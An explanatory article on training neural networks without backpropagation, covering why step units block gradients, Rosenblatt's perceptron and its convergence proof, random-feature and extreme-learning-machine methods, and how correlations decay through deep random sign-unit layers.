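# Training neural networks without backpropagation, and what hard-threshold units do to learning

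## How networks are trained and why a step unit stops backpropagation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, whose connections have adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means finding weights that bring its outputs close to the right answers on a set of examples. Nearly all networks in use today learn by backpropagation, which computes the derivative of the error with respect to every weight by working backwards from the output. Researchers have long looked for ways to change this procedure or do without it. One particularly strong reason is the step unit, whose output jumps from one value to another when its input crosses a threshold, because backpropagation cannot train the weights that come before it in the network.

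The field began with step units. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, introduced in 1958, was a single layer of them. Friesen and Domingos recount in *Deep Learning as a Mixed Convex-Combinatorial Optimization Problem* (2017) that researchers turned to smoother units because gradient descent could not train several layers of hard thresholds.

### Units, weights and loss

A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, called its activation function, to the total, a. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the answer, and any layers in between are hidden. One common activation function is the logistic curve, f(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Another is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The step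 function H(a) is 1 when a is above 0 and 0 otherwise; a variant, sign(a), takes the values +1 and −1. A step unit with a threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to one with a threshold of 0 and a bias of −0.5.

The loss is a single number for how wrong the outputs are. A standard choice is half the squared difference between the output y and the desired output d, summed over outputs and examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing each weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

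Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w

Here E is the loss and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the change. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the derivatives from a small random batch of examples at each update.

Hidden units are hard to train because the examples specify only what the output should be. Working out how much each weight contributed to the error is called the credit assignment problem. For example, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its middle. A single input carries no evidence about symmetry, so direct connections from inputs to output cannot do the task. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs, gradient descent had found, without being given the solution, weights for two hidden units that were equal in size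 and opposite in sign on either side of the middle. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical pattern therefore cancel to zero, which leaves both units off.

### Backpropagation through one hidden unit

Take the smallest network that has a hidden unit. The input is x = 1, the weight into the hidden unit is w₁ = 0.2, the hidden unit's threshold is 0.5, and its activation function f is the logistic curve. The output is the hidden value times a second weight, w₂ = 0.8. The desired output is d = 1. The forward pass gives:

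a = w₁x − 0.5 = −0.3

h = f(a) ≈ 0.426

y = w₂h ≈ 0.340

E = ½(y − d)² ≈ 0.218

The backward pass applies the chain rule, by which the derivative of a composed function is the product of the derivatives of its parts. For the output weight the product is short:

∂E/∂w₂ = (y − d) · h ≈ −0.660 × 0.426 ≈ −0.281

For the hidden weight it has to go through the hidden unit:

∂E/∂w₁ = (y − d) · w₂ · f′(a) · x ≈ −0.660 × 0.8 × 0.244 × 1 ≈ −0.129

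The factor f′(a) is the slope of the activation function at the current input. Both derivatives are negative, so both weights should go up. With a learning rate of 1, they become 0.329 and 1.081, and the loss falls from 0.218 to 0.128.

Larger networks repeat the same operation. Write δ for the derivative of the loss with respect to a unit's total input. For a hidden unit j that feeds units k in the layer above,

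δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

and the derivative for any weight is the δ of the unit it feeds times the output of the unit it comes from. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, derived this recursion and pointed out that the backward pass has the same computational complexity as the forward pass. The saving comes from reuse: the procedure computes each δ once and applies it to every weight entering that unit. Nudging the weights one at a time to measure their effects would take a separate forward pass for each, which is hopeless for a network with billions of them.

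Each hidden unit's δ includes the slope f′ of its activation function as a factor, so a unit on a flat part of its curve passes almost nothing back. For a logistic unit with output h, the slope is h(1 − h), which peaks at 0.25 when h is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as h nears 0 or 1. A step unit's slope is zero everywhere except at its threshold.

### The same unit with a step

Now put H in place of the logistic curve and keep everything else. With w₁ = 0.2 the hidden unit receives −0.3 and outputs 0. Raise the weight to 0.21, or 0.3, or 0.49, and the output is still 0. At 0.51 it is 1. Plotted against w₁, the loss is a flat shelf at 0.5, then a cliff at w₁ = 0.5, then another flat shelf at 0.02. A good value of w₁ is not far away, but nothing in the slope at 0.2 points towards it:

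∂E/∂w₁ = (0 − 1) × 0.8 × 0 × 1 = 0

The error here is as large as it can be, but the weight does not change. In the 1986 chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues excluded threshold units from their method because the derivative "is infinite at the threshold and zero elsewhere". Even an input exactly at the threshold would not give a usable slope.

A single layer of step units can stop backpropagation from training all the weights below it, including those that feed the step layer itself. The derivative for an earlier weight is a sum over all the paths by which that weight can affect the loss. If every path crosses the step layer, every term in the sum has a factor of zero, so the derivative is zero. Using more examples does not help, because an average of zeros is zero, and neither does changing the loss function. Some derivative would get through only if a connection skipped the step layer.

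Above the step layer, training works as usual, because the output weight's derivative, (y − d) · h, doesn't include the hidden unit's slope. If w₁ were 0.8, the hidden unit would output 1 and the derivative for w₂ would be −0.2, so w₂ would improve. For an input that leaves the hidden unit off, h is 0 and so is the derivative, but a layer of many units will usually have some that are on. An output layer that is itself made of step units needs a different rule, and the perceptron rule works. Friesen and Domingos describe the last layer of a step network as a set of perceptrons that take the hidden outputs as their data.

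A larger change can still affect the loss where the derivative is zero. In *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport*, Le (2026) measured this on a network with values rounded to 8-bit integers, which turns a smooth function into a staircase of small steps. When pairs of points were 0.00001 apart, 99.5% had identical losses. At a distance of 0.001, only 0.04% did. A method that compares points far enough apart can therefore get information from the loss, but it has to evaluate the loss many times.

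### Four questions about step networks

The zero gradient stops backpropagation, but it doesn't show that step networks compute too little or need too much data, as is often assumed. Shalev-Shwartz's *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a lecture course at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, treats what a network can compute, how much data it needs and how hard it is to train as separate questions, and they have different answers.

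Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021), in *Neural networks with linear threshold activations*, proved that step networks with a linear output can represent all piecewise-constant functions and no others. These are the functions that divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and take one value on each. Two hidden layers are always enough, but one is sometimes too few when there are two or more inputs. If errors on the boundaries between regions do not matter, a function with p regions needs at most p(p + 1)/2 + 1 units. A network able to compute every function of n binary inputs must have a number of units exponential in n. Most of those functions are of no interest, however, and Shalev-Shwartz gives a more useful bound. For any function a computer can calculate in T steps, a step network of size proportional to T² is enough.

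The classical estimate of how much data is needed to learn the weights uses the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if its classifiers can produce every possible labelling of those points with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. A single step unit with one input has a VC dimension of 2, because it shatters two points on a line but not three, where the labelling 1, 0, 1 would require its output to switch twice. The number of examples that guarantees good performance on new data grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

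The VC dimension of a step network with W weights grows as W log W. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, credit the upper bound to Cover (1968) and to Baum and Haussler (1989), and the matching lower bound to Maass (1994). The upper bound comes from counting the ways a network can label m given points. Changing the weights changes the output on those points only when some unit crosses its threshold, which limits the network to (4em)ᵂ different labellings when m is at least W. Shattering the points requires all 2ᵐ labellings, so m can be no larger than W log₂(4em), which means it is at most of order W log W.

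Going from one million weights to two million thus multiplies the data requirement by about 2.1, and the requirement does not depend on depth. For ReLU networks it is about W L log W, where L is the number of layers, and for logistic-type units it is at least of order W². By this measure step units need less data than the smooth units that replaced them, so the data requirement is no reason to give up on step units. Their advantage is mostly theoretical, because storing each weight in a fixed number of bits brings the VC dimension down to order W for any activation function, as Shalev-Shwartz notes.

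Fitting even a small step network to data is NP-hard in general. However, Khalife and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best weights in time polynomial in the number of examples, provided that the number of inputs and the architecture are fixed. The exponent is the number of inputs times the width of the first hidden layer, so it reaches 100 with ten inputs and ten units. Ergen, Gulluk and colleagues (2023) show in *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* that, with enough hidden units, the training problem becomes convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

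Gradient descent does not find good weights for a network with unmodified step units, and *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) calls the resulting gradient "completely useless". A network is trainable by a given procedure if that procedure finds good weights for it. Learnable is the broader term: a function is learnable if some efficient procedure can find a good predictor for it from a feasible amount of data. Step networks that plain gradient descent cannot train may well compute functions that are learnable by other means.

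### Why look for alternatives

Much of the interest in alternatives to backpropagation comes from concerns unrelated to step units, including memory use. The derivative for w₂ above contains h, so the computer must keep h from the forward pass until the backward pass uses it, as it must every hidden value in the network. According to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026), at large batch sizes these stored activations can take up nearly all the memory used in training. A standard remedy is to store activations for only some layers, typically the square root of the total number, and recompute the rest. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) compares this method with training from forward passes alone, which in principle requires memory for little beyond the weights.

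Physical hardware is another reason to look for alternatives to backpropagation. Some researchers build networks in which light or analog electronics does part of the computation. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) reports that many such devices have no straightforward way to extract the gradients. Engineers can differentiate a digital model of the device instead, but the model may leave out noise, misalignment and manufacturing flaws. Backpropagation also has to send errors back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, a requirement called weight transport. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) explains that, in a chip, this requires a separate backward data path and memory that circuits can read in transposed order. In 2024, however, Momeni and colleagues knew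 of no other method that had matched backpropagation's scale and performance.

Neuroscientists also object to weight transport, because nerve impulses travel one way along a fibre and no known mechanism copies the strengths of forward connections onto backward ones. The brain also has no obvious way to run a separate learning phase while keeping activity stored. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded in 1986 that their procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". These objections concern how brains learn, and they give engineers who train networks on graphics processors no reason to change methods.

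The remaining reason is that some useful components have no derivative. Step units are attractive in hardware because each output takes one bit, and Ergen and colleagues list savings in memory, computation and energy. Spiking units, which accumulate input over time and emit an all-or-nothing pulse, have the same flat response, as do networks that round their values or route each input to one of several modules.

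### What drives the update

The alternatives are easiest to compare by what determines the change in a hidden weight.

Some methods use only loss values. They perturb the weights, measure whether the loss rises or falls, and adjust the weights accordingly. Evolution strategies do this with many random perturbations at once. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) recommends such methods for non-differentiable parts and black boxes, but warns that they converge more slowly and need more evaluations, especially when there are many weights. They work with step units if the perturbations are large enough to push units across their thresholds.

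Other methods keep a backward pass but change the signal in it. The straight-through estimator replaces the step's zero slope, f′, with an invented nonzero one. Feedback alignment replaces the forward weights in the backward pass with fixed random ones. This removes weight transport but leaves the factor f′ in the formula, so feedback alignment alone cannot get an error signal through a step unit.

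Another group of methods gives each layer its own objective. Target propagation assigns desired outputs to hidden units, and each layer adjusts its weights to produce them. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation let the units' activity settle into a state where an energy function is low, then update the weights using only information from neighbouring units. The Forward-Forward algorithm trains each layer to tell real examples from false ones.

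Ikemoto instead classifies methods by whether they recover the true gradient. This is a sensible test of quality for smooth networks, but in a network of fixed step units the true gradient is zero, so a method that recovered it perfectly would learn nothing below the last step layer. Ikemoto's network avoids this problem by adding noise to the threshold, so that the average output changes smoothly with the input and has a nonzero slope to estimate.

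Two approaches need no signal to the hidden weights. Exact search goes through the possible behaviours of the hidden units and picks the best. The other approach, which takes far less computation, leaves the hidden weights at random values and trains only the output layer. The step units don't block this training because they come before the output layer.

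## The perceptron: random hidden units with a trained output

The word "perceptron" now usually means a single step unit with trainable weights. Frank Rosenblatt's original machine also had a hidden layer of step units whose input connections were random and fixed. Training changed only the connections from the hidden layer to the output.

*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described three kinds of unit. Sensory units respond to light at points on an artificial retina. Each association unit adds up the signals from a random selection of sensory units, counting some as positive and some as negative, and fires if the total reaches its threshold. Response units add up the weighted signals from the association units and give the answer. Rosenblatt's team built the Mark I Perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory and first showed it to the public in June 1960. It had 400 photocells, 512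 association units and eight response units. Engineers wired the photocells to the association units through a plugboard, following a table of random numbers. The trainable weights were potentiometers, which electric motors turned during learning.

The random wiring came from Rosenblatt's view that the brain's most important networks are largely random at birth. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model".

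### The perceptron rule

Take one response unit. Let x be the list of hidden outputs for an example, with a constant 1 in front so that the bias becomes an ordinary weight. Write w · x for the sum of each weight times its input. The unit outputs sign(w · x), and the desired output d is +1 or −1. After each example, the perceptron rule is:

if d(w · x) > 0, leave w alone; otherwise replace w with w + d x

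A total of exactly zero counts as a mistake. After a mistake, the rule adds the example to the weights if the answer should have been +1 and subtracts it if the answer should have been −1. Both changes move the total for that example toward the correct sign. The rule does not use the slope of the output unit, so the unit can be a step function.

Suppose the unit has to learn AND. It receives two inputs, each +1 or −1, and should output +1 only when both are +1. The weights start at zero, and the first pass through the four cases goes as follows.

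| x (constant, x₁, x₂) | d | w · x | Mistake? | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | +1 | 0 | yes | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, −1) | −1 | 1 | yes | (0, 0, 2) |
| (1, −1, 1) | −1 | 2 | yes | (−1, 1, 1) |
| (1, −1, −1) | −1 | −3 | no | (−1, 1, 1) |

On the second pass the totals are 1, −1, −1 and −3. All four signs are correct, so the weights stay as they are.

It matters that correct answers leave the weights unchanged. Rosenblatt also analysed a procedure that adjusts the weights at every presentation, right or wrong. Suppose two images, one in each class, each activate one hidden unit of their own and one that they share. If the positive image appears ten times as often as the negative one, the shared unit's weight increases ten times for every time it decreases. It soon outweighs the negative weight of the rarer image's own unit, and the network misclassifies that image, even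 if training began with correct weights.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

The perceptron rule always stops making mistakes eventually if some set of weights classifies every example correctly. Let u be such a set of weights, scaled to length 1, and let γ be the smallest value of d(u · x) over all the examples. This is the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. Let R be the length of the longest x. The proof is based on how M mistakes change weights that start at zero.

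Each mistake adds d x to w, so it raises u · w by d(u · x), which is at least γ. After M mistakes:

u · w ≥ Mγ

Each mistake also changes the squared length of w, from ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + 2d(w · x) + ‖x‖². The middle term is zero or negative, because the unit had just got this example wrong, and the last term is at most R². After M mistakes:

‖w‖² ≤ MR²

Since u has length 1, u · w cannot exceed ‖w‖. Putting the two results together gives Mγ ≤ R√M, and therefore:

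M ≤ (R/γ)²

For AND, R is √3 and the best possible margin is 1/√3, so the bound is nine mistakes. The run above made three. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights or examples, but it is very weak when the margin is narrow. With R = 1 and γ = 0.001, the bound is a million mistakes.

Albert Novikoff gave this short proof in 1962. Rosenblatt's longer proof covers any order of presentation, as long as every example keeps recurring. He warned that his bounds were "generally quite poor" estimates of training time. He also showed that the weights can reach a solution when each mistake triggers a change of random sign, with equal probability of being right or wrong. The weights keep changing at random until they reach a solution, then stay there because there are no more mistakes. This result requires a finite number of possible weight settings and sets no limit on training time.

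### XOR and the need for hidden units

Exclusive or (XOR) is +1 when two inputs differ and −1 when they match. No output unit connected directly to the inputs can compute it. With a bias w₀, the totals for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to 2w₀, and so do the totals for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two totals must be positive and the last two negative, so 2w₀ would have to be both positive and negative. If the perceptron rule runs on these four cases in the order used for AND, it makes four mistakes in the first pass, and the corrections bring the weights back to (0, 0, 0). It then repeats the same four mistakes forever.

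Two fixed hidden units make XOR learnable by a perceptron. One fires when at least one input is +1, and the other fires only when both are. Their outputs are 0, 0 when both inputs are −1, 1, 0 when the inputs differ, and 1, 1 when both are +1. Applied to these outputs, the perceptron rule makes nine mistakes and settles on a bias of −1 and weights of 2 and −2. The totals for the three cases are then −1, 1 and −1, as XOR requires.

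A designer chose those two units, but random ones would also work if there were enough of them. Some random step units fire for only one of the four input patterns. Once each pattern has such a unit, the output weights can produce any labelling. Rosenblatt used the same idea to prove that a perceptron with a separate hidden unit for each possible black-and-white image on its retina can solve every classification of those images. He called this solution "clearly uneconomical". A retina of 400 points would need about 10¹²⁰ hidden units.

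Rosenblatt proved that if there are more images than association units, the perceptron cannot learn at least one way of sorting the images into two classes. For a fixed number of units, the share of sortings it can learn approaches zero as the number of images grows. Thomas Cover later calculated a practical limit of about two randomly labelled examples per trained weight. A response unit connected to all 512 association units of the Mark I could therefore memorise random labels for about 1,000 images. Real categories are easier to learn than random labels when similar images belong to the same category.

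### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proves limits on machines with fixed hidden units and a trained output, although it has a reputation for proving that neural networks cannot compute XOR. The limits come from how many points of the retina each hidden unit depends on. The largest such number is the order of the machine. A hidden unit may compute any function of its inputs, and there may be any number of hidden units.

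Minsky and Papert proved that a machine of this kind can determine whether the number of active points is odd or even only if at least one hidden unit depends on every point. This task is called parity, and XOR is parity with two inputs. They also proved that, to determine whether a figure is all in one piece, at least one hidden unit must depend on a number of points that grows without limit as the retina grows. Both results were bad news for engineers, who preferred hidden units with few connections because they were easier to build.

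The parity result does not apply to hidden units connected to the whole retina. With n such units, a network can compute the parity of n inputs. The first unit fires when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on up to n. Output weights that alternate between +1 and −1 give a total of 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 when an even number are. The XOR network above is the case n = 2. Minsky and Papert noted in their book that step units are enough to build a universal computer.

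They had no comparable theorem about machines with several trained layers. They called their view that the extension to such machines would be "sterile" an intuitive judgement. In a 1971 report they wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about machines whose hidden units are perceptrons, and that they believed such machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron. The parity network is a counterexample, because its hidden units are perceptrons and parity has the highest possible order.

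In 1969, the field lacked a good way to train the hidden units. Rosenblatt had already tried, and his book has a chapter on variable connections into the hidden layer, with a section on "back-propagating error correction procedures".

### What one random layer preserves

A random hidden layer is useful only if its outputs still reflect which inputs were alike. For step units there is an exact formula. Take a layer of sign units with no biases and random weights that favour no direction, such as independent draws from a normal distribution. If two inputs are separated by an angle θ, measured in radians, the expected fraction of units that respond differently to them is:

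θ/π

This follows from the geometry of the plane that contains both inputs and the origin. Each unit's boundary crosses this plane in a straight line through the origin, and every direction for that line is equally likely. The unit responds differently to the two inputs only if its line passes between them. As the line turns through half a circle, or π radians, it lies between them for θ radians of the turn. Therefore, a third of the units respond differently to inputs 60 degrees apart, and half respond differently to inputs at right angles.

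With 1,000 units and an angle of 60 degrees between two inputs, about 333 units give different outputs for the two, give or take 15. Counting them gives the angle to within about three degrees, and using four times as many units halves the error. So a wide random layer of step units keeps nearly all the information about angles, even though each unit outputs only one bit. It loses the length of the input, because doubling every input value leaves every sign unchanged.

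The formula also explains how a trained output generalises from one input to another. When the perceptron rule corrects a mistake on x, it adds d x to the weights. This changes the total for another input x′ by d(x · x′), and with N sign units x · x′ is about N(1 − 2θ/π). If x′ is 60 degrees from x, its total changes by about a third as much as the total for x. At 90 degrees the change is about zero, and beyond that it is in the opposite direction. Rosenblatt called this overlap the generalization coefficient.

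The 1958 paper gives a condition for this kind of generalisation to succeed, although its network was less symmetrical, with sparse connections and positive thresholds. Learning beats chance if a hidden unit that fires for one image is more likely than usual to fire for others in the same class, and less likely than usual to fire for images in the other class. For units with no bias that output 0 or 1, this would mean angles below 90 degrees between images in the same class and above 90 degrees between images in different classes. When the images had no such structure, Rosenblatt found "no basis for generalization". He also reported that the perceptron had great difficulty with relations, such as naming the object to the left of a square.

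This applies to a single random layer. Each further random layer changes the similarities again, so the formula alone does not show that a deep network preserves information.

### Random features, extreme learning machines and reservoirs

The overlap 1 − 2θ/π is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Kernel methods make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples, and standard versions also compare the examples with one another, which takes a table of ten billion entries for 100,000 examples. In the late 2000s Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed random features, a method that needs less computation. It draws a few thousand random functions whose average overlap matches the kernel and trains a linear output on them. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) trace the basic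 idea back to Rosenblatt's random connections.

Guang-Bin Huang and colleagues popularised a similar design in 2006 as the extreme learning machine. *Extreme Learning Machine design for dealing with unrepresentative features* (2019) credits the first use of random weights to earlier work by Schmidt and colleagues, though the Mark I was older than either. The main difference from Rosenblatt's machine is the training of the output. As *Extreme Entropy Machines* (2015) explains, the extreme learning machine replaces repeated corrections with linear regression. Put the hidden outputs in a table Φ, with a row for each example and a column for each hidden unit, and let T hold the desired outputs. The method looks for the output weights β that minimise

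‖Φβ − T‖²

and a standard formula, the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, gives the answer in one calculation. Where several answers fit equally well, it picks the one with the smallest weights. *Integer-Only Operations on Extreme Learning Machine Test Time Classification* (2026) puts the speed-up over gradient descent at a factor of a thousand for networks with one hidden layer.

The same 2026 paper gives the usual guarantee that random hidden weights let the output fit the examples exactly if there are as many hidden units as examples and the activation function is infinitely differentiable. Step units do not meet the differentiability condition, and an exact fit can be impossible with them because the network must give the same answer to any two examples that produce the same hidden outputs. By the θ/π formula, two inputs one degree apart have a 57% chance of producing identical outputs in a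 layer of 100 sign units without biases, and about a 0.4% chance with 1,000 units. Wang, Cao and Yuan (2014) point out in *A Study on Effectiveness of Extreme Learning Machine* that random weights can also leave some units redundant, and they propose selecting the hidden weights to prevent this.

An exact fit is not always desirable either. The 2019 paper on unrepresentative features argues that having about as many hidden units as examples leads to poor predictions on new data, but that having far more can improve them considerably. One likely reason is that an exact fit at that size may need very large weights, while a wider layer has many exact fits and the pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest weights.

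Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2006), in *Can threshold networks be trained directly?*, applied the method to step units. Most earlier methods had replaced the step with a steep logistic curve during training. Huang's group showed theoretically that this was unnecessary. They reported that their method predicted better than other threshold-network algorithms on real-world regression problems, trained much faster and had no settings to adjust by hand. This direct training works only because the hidden weights stay random, so the threshold units themselves are not trained, as in the Mark I. The convex formulation by Ergen and colleagues trains threshold networks more fully, because it optimises the hidden weights as well.

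Reservoir computing extends the idea to data that arrive over time. A reservoir is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, so its state depends on earlier inputs as well as the latest one. The input and feedback weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that turn the state into an output. Herbert Jaeger and Harald Haas published a well-known example in 2004. A useful reservoir has to retain traces of recent inputs without letting small disturbances overwhelm them. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Ogawa and colleagues in which changing only the biases switched such a network between settling down, behaving chaotically and having several stable states.

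### A single unit that random features cannot fit

Random hidden units have to cover every direction that might matter, because nothing adapts them to the task. Yehudai and Shamir begin with the simplest case, a linear function of n inputs. Gradient descent learns its n weights easily. But if the output can only combine n/2 or fewer random linear units, the squared error is almost certainly at least a quarter of the function's variance, because no combination of the random directions matches the function's direction closely enough.

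The cost is much higher for a single ReLU unit. Yehudai and Shamir take inputs from a normal distribution and a target unit whose weight vector has length n³. They prove that, for a suitable bias, any combination of r random features with an expected squared error of 1/50 or less must satisfy

r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(cn) / (200n⁴)

where the uᵢ are the output weights and c is a positive constant. So either the number of features or the size of the largest output weight has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Yehudai and Shamir suspect that large weights would not help and that the number of features must grow in any case, but they leave this as a conjecture. The features can be almost any functions chosen without knowledge of the target. Random step units qualify, and so do the outputs of deep random networks, so extra random layers do not get round the result.

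The proof uses a wave made by adding about 6n² ReLU units that share one direction but have different biases. The wave rises and falls many times along that direction. If the direction is random, any fixed function has almost no correlation with the wave, and the correlation shrinks exponentially with n. A moderate number of fixed features with moderate weights therefore cannot reproduce the wave. If they could fit every ReLU unit accurately, they could also fit the sum, so they must fail to fit at least one unit.

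The theorem only rules out very precise fits. A weight vector of length n³ makes the target's output vary on a scale of n³, which is a million for 100 inputs, while the permitted squared error is only 1/50. The theorem also covers shorter weight vectors, but only if the permitted error is smaller. It therefore leaves open whether a modest number of random features can give a rough fit, which may be all that a classifier needs. It does show that random features cannot account for everything that trained networks learn, because gradient descent can learn a single ReLU unit from the same kind of data.

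### Learning a mask or the biases

Some researchers leave every weight at its random value but train something else inside the network, such as a mask that switches off some of the connections. Zhou and colleagues (2019) learned a probability of keeping each weight and reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, improved on this with a method called edge-popup. Every weight gets a score, and the forward pass uses only the weights with the highest scores in each layer, for example the top 30%. For the weight w from unit i to unit j, the score s changes by:

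Δs = −ε · ∂E/∂aⱼ · w · hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the output of unit i and aⱼ is the total input to unit j. A connection's score goes up if including it would push aⱼ in the direction that lowers the loss. Choosing the top scores has zero slope, so the method uses the straight-through estimator to skip over that step when computing gradients.

Ramanujan and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A masked version of Wide ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, reached 73.3% accuracy using 20.6 million of its random weights. This matched the accuracy of ResNet-34, a smaller network with 21.8 million trained weights. Ordinary training of all 69 million weights in Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%. In the masked network, all the weights in a layer had the same size and a random sign. With normally distributed weights, its accuracy was 67.95%.

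Choosing a mask counts as tuning. Switching a connection off is the same as setting its weight to zero, so the method gives each weight two possible values and trains the choice between them. Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, all of which come from the training data through backpropagation. The CIFAR-10 experiments support this, since the network's outputs became random as the share of weights kept approached 100%, leaving nothing to choose. The result is good evidence that networks can work with very crude weights, but not that a deep network can do useful work before anything has tuned its connections.

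The other option is to train the biases. Williams and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer of ReLU units with random input and output weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region when only the biases are trained. In the proof, a very wide random layer is likely to contain units close to those of any network that approximates the function. Strongly negative biases switch off all the other units, so the biases act as a mask over whole units. The proof requires enormous widths, but in experiments a layer of 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-classification tasks with one set of random weights and a separate set of biases for each task. On most of the tasks, its accuracy was close to that of a fully trained network of the same size, with 32,000 trained parameters per task instead of about 25 million.

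Neither method has yet solved the problem of hidden step units. Ramanujan and colleagues used ReLU units, and the derivative ∂E/∂aⱼ in their score update would be zero for a hidden step unit. The theorem about biases requires a continuous activation function, and Williams and colleagues leave the step function to future work. Even if the theorem extends to step functions, backpropagation could not find the biases, because their derivatives would also be zero.

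## How far a signal travels through an untrained network of step units

One wide random layer of sign units keeps nearly all the information about the angle between two inputs, but in a deep stack of untrained step units the signal lasts only a few layers. Each layer moves the similarity of two inputs towards a value that does not depend on the inputs. After nine layers of 1,000 units, random variation is larger than the remaining difference in similarity between a similar pair and an unrelated pair.

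### Two inputs in a wide random network

The calculation uses mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces a sum over many units with its average. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) used it to follow pairs of inputs through deep networks with random weights. The weights and biases come from normal distributions with mean 0. Each weight has variance v/n, where n is the number of units in the layer below, and each bias has variance b. A unit's total input is the sum of many independent random terms, so in a wide layer the totals are close to normally distributed.

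Two quantities then describe a pair of inputs at each layer: the typical size of the totals and the correlation C between the totals that the two inputs produce. C is 1 for identical inputs, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Without biases, C is the cosine of the angle between the two patterns of activity in the layer below.

The size settles quickly. In Poole and colleagues' networks of tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, it typically took about four layers, while the correlation took about 20. With sign units the size is constant after the first hidden layer, because every output is +1 or −1. That leaves only the correlation to follow, and each layer changes it by a fixed rule:

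C (next layer) = M(C)

The map M depends on the activation function and the two variances. In a very wide network, it does not depend on the particular random weights.

Repeated application of M brings C to a fixed point C\*, where M(C\*) = C\*. Close to that point, each layer multiplies the remaining difference between C and C\* by the slope of M there, called χ (chi). After L layers the difference has shrunk by a factor of χᴸ, which can also be written e^(−L/ξ), with

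ξ = −1/ln χ

This is the depth scale, the number of layers over which the difference shrinks by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A slope of 0.9 gives a depth scale of 9.5 layers, and a slope of 0.99 gives about 100. Once C reaches the fixed point, it no longer carries information about how similar the inputs were.

### The boundary between order and chaos

In a tanh network, the outcome depends on the slope of the map at C = 1, where the two inputs are identical. If the weights are small compared with the biases, this slope is below 1, so every pair of inputs becomes more alike and C approaches 1. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase, where the weights are larger, the slope exceeds 1, so inputs that start close together move apart and C settles at a lower value. In both phases, C approaches its fixed point exponentially fast.

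On the boundary between the phases, χ is exactly 1 and the depth scale is infinite. In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues proposed that a random network can be trained only if its depth is not much greater than its depth scale. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with weight variances from 1 to 4. Training worked up to a depth of about six depth scales, where the signal has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. This limit did not noticeably depend on the dataset, the length of training or the optimiser, and they had no explanation for the number six.

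Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, destroys the boundary because it gives two identical inputs different patterns of activity. C = 1 is then no longer a fixed point, and the depth scale is finite at every weight variance. Switching off just 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

### The map for sign units

For sign units without biases, the map follows from the θ/π formula, which gives the outputs for two inputs at an angle θ a correlation of 1 − 2θ/π. Since C is the cosine of θ, θ equals π/2 − arcsin C, and therefore:

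M(C) = (2/π) arcsin C

The weight variance does not affect how far a signal travels, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves every sign unchanged. The depth limit does not require normally distributed weights either. *Critical initialisation in continuous approximations of binary neural networks* (2019) analyses sign units with random weights of +1 and −1 and also finds that correlations cannot travel to arbitrary depth.

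Take two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, which are about 26 degrees apart, and apply the map repeatedly.

| Layer | Correlation | Units that differ, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.900 | |
| 1 | 0.713 | 144 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 247 |
| 3 | 0.337 | 331 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 391 |
| 5 | 0.141 | 430 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 471 |
| 9 | 0.023 | 488 |

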